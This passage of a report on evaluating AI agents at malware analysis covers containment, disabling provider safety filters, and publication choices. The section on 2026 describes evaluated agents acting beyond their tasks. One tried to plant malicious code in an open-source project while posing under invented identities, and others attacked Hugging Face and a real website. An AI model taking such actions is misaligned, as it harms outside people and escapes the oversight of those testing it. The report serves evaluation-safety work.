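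Disarmed malware can be analyzed statically but not dynamically. An agent can't run the file to see what it does, and a packed sample won't unpack itself. Disarmed files are therefore a reasonable test for a model that only reads code, but a poor one for agents that can use a debugger.

Sophos and ReversingLabs also left the benign programs out of the collection, because of possible intellectual property problems rather than safety, and published only measurements taken from about 9.5 million of them. A researcher testing a new way of reading the files can therefore measure how much malware it catches, but not how many harmless programs it wrongly flags. Harang and Rudd acknowledge that this hinders direct comparisons between models. Evaluators could add benign programs from elsewhere, but they would have to alter the headers to match the malware's, or a model could use the difference to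 recognise the malware.

Disarming malware samples reliably prevents accidents, but it only delays a determined person. Sophos AI's announcement of its 2020 release, *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset*, concedes that a skilled attacker might learn from the samples or build attack tools with them. It argues that restoring a sample takes knowledge, skill and time, and that attackers have easier sources. The claim about easier sources is well supported. According to *EMBER2024*, a public collection called VirusShare offers more than 41 million malware files for download, over four times as many as the Sophos release.

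Sophos AI also expected the malware to be less dangerous because of its age. The newest samples were about twenty months old at release, and the company assumed that the servers they reported to were already gone. It did not report measuring this, and malware that needs no server would be no safer. Where the servers are gone, the malware is safer to run, but a recording of it may contain little for a model to explain. Only 39.7% of the samples that Rossow and colleagues ran showed any network activity, and some of those only tried and failed to reach a server.

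Researchers can avoid using real malware by writing imitations. The implants that Spence and colleagues wrote for SRE-Bench simulate six behaviours, including ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and spreading to other machines. An implant activates only inside a sandbox and with a key, writes files only in a designated area and can contact only the machine it runs on. Its "ransomware" changes only specially marked files, and its "mining" is a small, fake calculation.

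Some of these precautions also improve the measurement. Each run has a new key that determines the names, locations and network ports the implant uses, so an agent can't succeed by reusing a cleanup tool from an earlier run.

Implants take much expert work, however, and they may not behave like real malware. Rossow and colleagues raised a similar doubt about eight earlier studies in which researchers had controlled the malware themselves. They thought it unlikely, without further justification, that the malware behaved as it would on a victim's computer. The doubt applies even more to an implant, which has never been used against a victim. A good score on an implant shows that an agent can understand imitation malware, but researchers would need some tests on real malware to find out how well that ability transfers.

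### Containing malware

Researchers who run real malware need to contain it, which means limiting what it can do to anyone outside the test. In their 2012 paper, Rossow and colleagues wrote that researchers should at a minimum redirect spam and attempts to infect other computers, and detect and suppress denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. They added that researchers should describe these measures in their papers, along with any effect on the results.

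Few papers mentioned containment at the time. The survey covered 36 papers published between 2006 and 2011, and containment was relevant to 28 of them. Judging by the published percentages, about twenty of the 28 didn't mention it, six had used it, and two said they hadn't. Papers at the leading conferences omitted it nearly as often. Researchers who didn't mention precautions may still have taken them, and many may have thought them too routine to describe, but readers and reviewers couldn't tell.

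The same guidelines recommend that researchers consider giving malware internet access. Much malware does nothing interesting until it reaches the server that controls it, so blocking access makes an experiment safer but less realistic. In their own tests, Rossow and colleagues let the malware contact its servers, but redirected harmful traffic to decoy machines, limited the number of connections and the bandwidth, and watched for breaches with an intrusion-detection system.

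Even careful containment can change what malware does. The researchers saw some spam-sending programs stop running when a local server accepted all their mail. An evaluator who gave a model the report from such a run might mark the model wrong for not describing the spam, even though the malware had shut itself down early.

This older approach works best when researchers know what kinds of harm to expect. For example, a filter can look for the messages that a spam program sends. But an agent can choose among many actions while it runs, including harmful uses of ordinary websites that the filter allows. Evaluators who give agents an internet connection therefore can't rely on blocking familiar kinds of attack traffic.

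### Containing an agent

Spence and colleagues removed the grading code and reference solutions from the isolated containers where SRE-Bench's agents work. This protects the score more than it protects the outside world, since an agent that found the answers could skip the analysis. When an agent submits a cleanup tool for the malware tasks, the grader runs it in another container with limited resources and no network. The second container matters because the tool is new code that nobody has checked.

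Some tasks require an agent's program to communicate with another system, so the researchers supplied their own. For the protocol tasks, the program talks to a server that the team wrote, over one connection that allows at most 64 messages. For the firmware tasks, it sends up to 5,000 commands per session to an emulated device. The limits mainly prevent an agent from guessing the answer, but the server and emulated device show that a test can include realistic communication without involving anyone else's systems.

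An agent without internet access can't download a missing tool or look up documentation, so it may score lower than it would when used by an analyst. Evaluators can offset much of this disadvantage by installing the tools beforehand, as the SRE-Bench team did. Isolation also makes some scores more meaningful. The files in SOREL-20M, for example, are labelled with the digital fingerprints of the original malware, which an agent with web access might use to look up a published analysis instead of reading the code.

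Evaluators can seldom test a commercial model in complete isolation, because the model runs on its developer's servers and the agent software has to connect to them. The safest setup allows only that connection.

A log of everything an agent did lets evaluators reconstruct a run and check whether the agent earned its score honestly, but any harm may already be done by the time they read it. A live monitor can stop a run before harm occurs. However, legitimate actions in a cyber test can look like attacks, and a monitor that mistakenly stops a run makes the model look less capable than it is. Evaluators should therefore report stopped runs separately from failures, as they should refusals.

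### Testing without the provider's filters

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, as GPT-6 Astra's did on SRE-Bench. Evaluators therefore need a way to test models without safeguards if they want to know what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

Few outsiders can test models with the safeguards turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can disable developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block misuse, because it is a trusted testing partner. The SRE-Bench tests without safeguards comprised 16,768 attempts, and Spence and colleagues put their cost at about $566,000 at token prices. Even with that money, a research group without ties to the developers could not repeat the tests, because they used settings inside OpenAI and Anthropic that customers can't obtain.

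Some defenders can also use a model with fewer filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme through which Anthropic offers Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

A model can't check a user's claim to be authorised during a conversation, so some safeguards rely on the provider vetting customers once, before giving them access to a restricted model that refuses less. But students, small companies and independent researchers are probably the least likely to be invited, and people without access can't check results that depend on that model. An attacker could also gain access to it by stealing an account.

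Switching the filters off may also remove a safeguard against an agent doing harm during the test, so evaluators who do this have a stronger reason to restrict the agent's network access and watch it closely. In July 2026, AISI tested agents with the filters off and with open internet access.

### What went wrong in 2026

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two of its simulated cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some of the actions had limited effects.

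| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The breakdown of the ten runs follows from AISI's statement that both of Sol's actions happened in a single run. About one in five of Mythos 5's runs went wrong, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Agents in later runs also found and used things an earlier agent had left online, so the runs influenced one another.

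That influence would have been a problem even if nobody outside had been at risk, because evaluators calculate success rates on the assumption that each run is a separate attempt. An agent that benefits from another's work violates that assumption. AISI gave every run internet access, which connected agents it meant to test separately.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't break out of their sandbox. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough. Some of the task instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had the information they needed. Nobody had explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, because the need for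 this instruction hadn't been clear with earlier models.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Staff could therefore stop the runs quickly, but for about three days nobody knew they needed to. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

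AISI has announced several changes, each of which answers one of these weaknesses. The costs in the last column are inferences.

| Weakness | Change | Likely cost to the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access was open by default | Staff must justify access, and cyber ranges will have finer network controls | Agents may lack tools or information that a real attacker would have |
| Nobody was watching the runs | Live monitoring will flag or block actions outside the task | A mistaken block could end a legitimate attempt |
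| Some tasks seemed impossible as set | Extra checks will confirm that each task is correctly described and solvable | Little beyond staff time, and the scores become easier to interpret |

AISI also recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. AISI is checking its older tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages, iTnews reported. No team could read that many messages closely, so a search on this scale depends on software that may overlook an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

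Other tests failed in different ways that summer. In July, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to an August investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

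CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes another case, in which the security company Irregular was testing OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag exercise on 29 July when a misconfiguration gave the models access to the public internet. They misidentified a real site as part of the test and exploited it. Irregular told OpenAI that it had dealt with the problems and added safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how outside companies test its models, including how it handles requests for internet access and what should stop a test. Irregular plans to publish a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

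No single precaution would have prevented all of these incidents. Irregular could have caught its mistake by checking, before the models started, whether the test machine could reach an outside address. That check would not have helped AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose. AISI needed to question that decision, or at least have someone watch what the agents did with the connection.

Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), recommends similar safeguards for companies that use agents, including limiting the agents' permissions and beginning with clearly defined, lower-risk tasks. It published this advice on 24 July, the day before the first of AISI's unsanctioned actions. Most companies can follow it without losing much, but evaluators who set very narrow permissions may not see what the agent would do with broad ones.

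AISI's agents were trying to complete an attack exercise, so the incident doesn't show how often an agent would misbehave when asked to explain or clean up malware. Such an agent has less reason to contact strangers. But evaluators test malware analysis with the same models and some of the same tools, and an agent given a difficult file might also look for help or answers outside the task. Until researchers have measured this, it would be unwise to give a malware-analysis agent open internet access just because its task is defensive. A model that only answers questions about pasted code could not have taken any of the 19 actions.

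### Deciding what to publish

Evaluators have to decide how much of a test to share. Spence and colleagues keep SRE-Bench's binaries and tasks private, but other researchers can ask them to evaluate a model or agent. The team then runs the test in its own environment and reports the results.

The stated reason is to keep the programs out of future models' training data. Because models may also train on the paper, the team left out details that would give away an answer and replaced the names of important algorithms with those of substitutes of similar difficulty. The researchers then masked the program-specific details they had disclosed and confirmed that an agent with a small model could recover them from the binaries within 200 requests, which suggests that the paper gives a future model little help.

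Secrecy probably makes SRE-Bench safer as well, though the researchers don't give this as a reason for it. The team built 44 protections against analysis and believes more than half have no public implementation, so releasing them could give malware authors working examples to copy.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) withheld material from *ALIBI* mainly to prevent misuse. The paper studies how text controlled by an attacker can mislead a language model that is judging malware, a subject they describe as dual-use. They published the general kind of attack, their measurements and the lessons for defenders, but no malware samples, attack code or ready-made way to produce it. They ran the experiments on isolated machines and didn't submit working malware to online services that scan files with many antivirus products. As a result, their comparison with conventional antivirus software covered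 only Windows Defender.

SRE-Bench and CyberSOCEval give up different kinds of checking. Anyone who trusts the SRE-Bench team can have a new model tested under the same conditions as earlier ones. But the team's evaluation service would also repeat any mistake in the grader. If the grader wrongly rejected a correct cleanup tool, it would reject that tool every time, and the consistency might make the results look reliable. Outsiders can't examine SRE-Bench's code for mistakes like the one Microsoft's researchers found in CyberSOCEval.

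Other researchers can try to build their own version of the *ALIBI* test from its published description, but they can't run the original. If their results differ, they won't easily know whether the malware, the attack or the model caused the difference. Choi and colleagues add that providers update commercial models, so releasing every sample still wouldn't guarantee the same results later. They checked all their figures against the models' original answers, which guards against copying errors but doesn't let anyone else look for flaws in the experiment.

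Malware research had this difficulty long before language models. In a conference talk, *Why Is Our Security Research Failing?*, Botacin (2023) blames both confidentiality agreements that keep datasets private and takeovers of the servers that malware depends on. After a takeover, which can happen at any time, the same sample may behave differently even in an identical sandbox.

Evaluators who use existing malware can publish the files' fingerprints instead of the files themselves. A fingerprint identifies a file exactly but contains none of its code, so researchers with access to a malware collection can find the same sample without anyone else gaining a copy. Rossow and colleagues published the fingerprints of their own samples with the dates on which they ran them, but only 11% of the papers they surveyed had listed the samples analysed. Publishing fingerprints works less well for famous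 malware if evaluators want to keep the test unfamiliar to future models.

Fingerprints don't help with SRE-Bench, because only its developers have the files. They could instead release a program and its grader after replacing both. Outsiders could then check the old grader for mistakes without exposing the current test's answers to future models. The developers would have to leave out any protections that they still use or consider dangerous, and writing the replacements would take many more hours of expert work.
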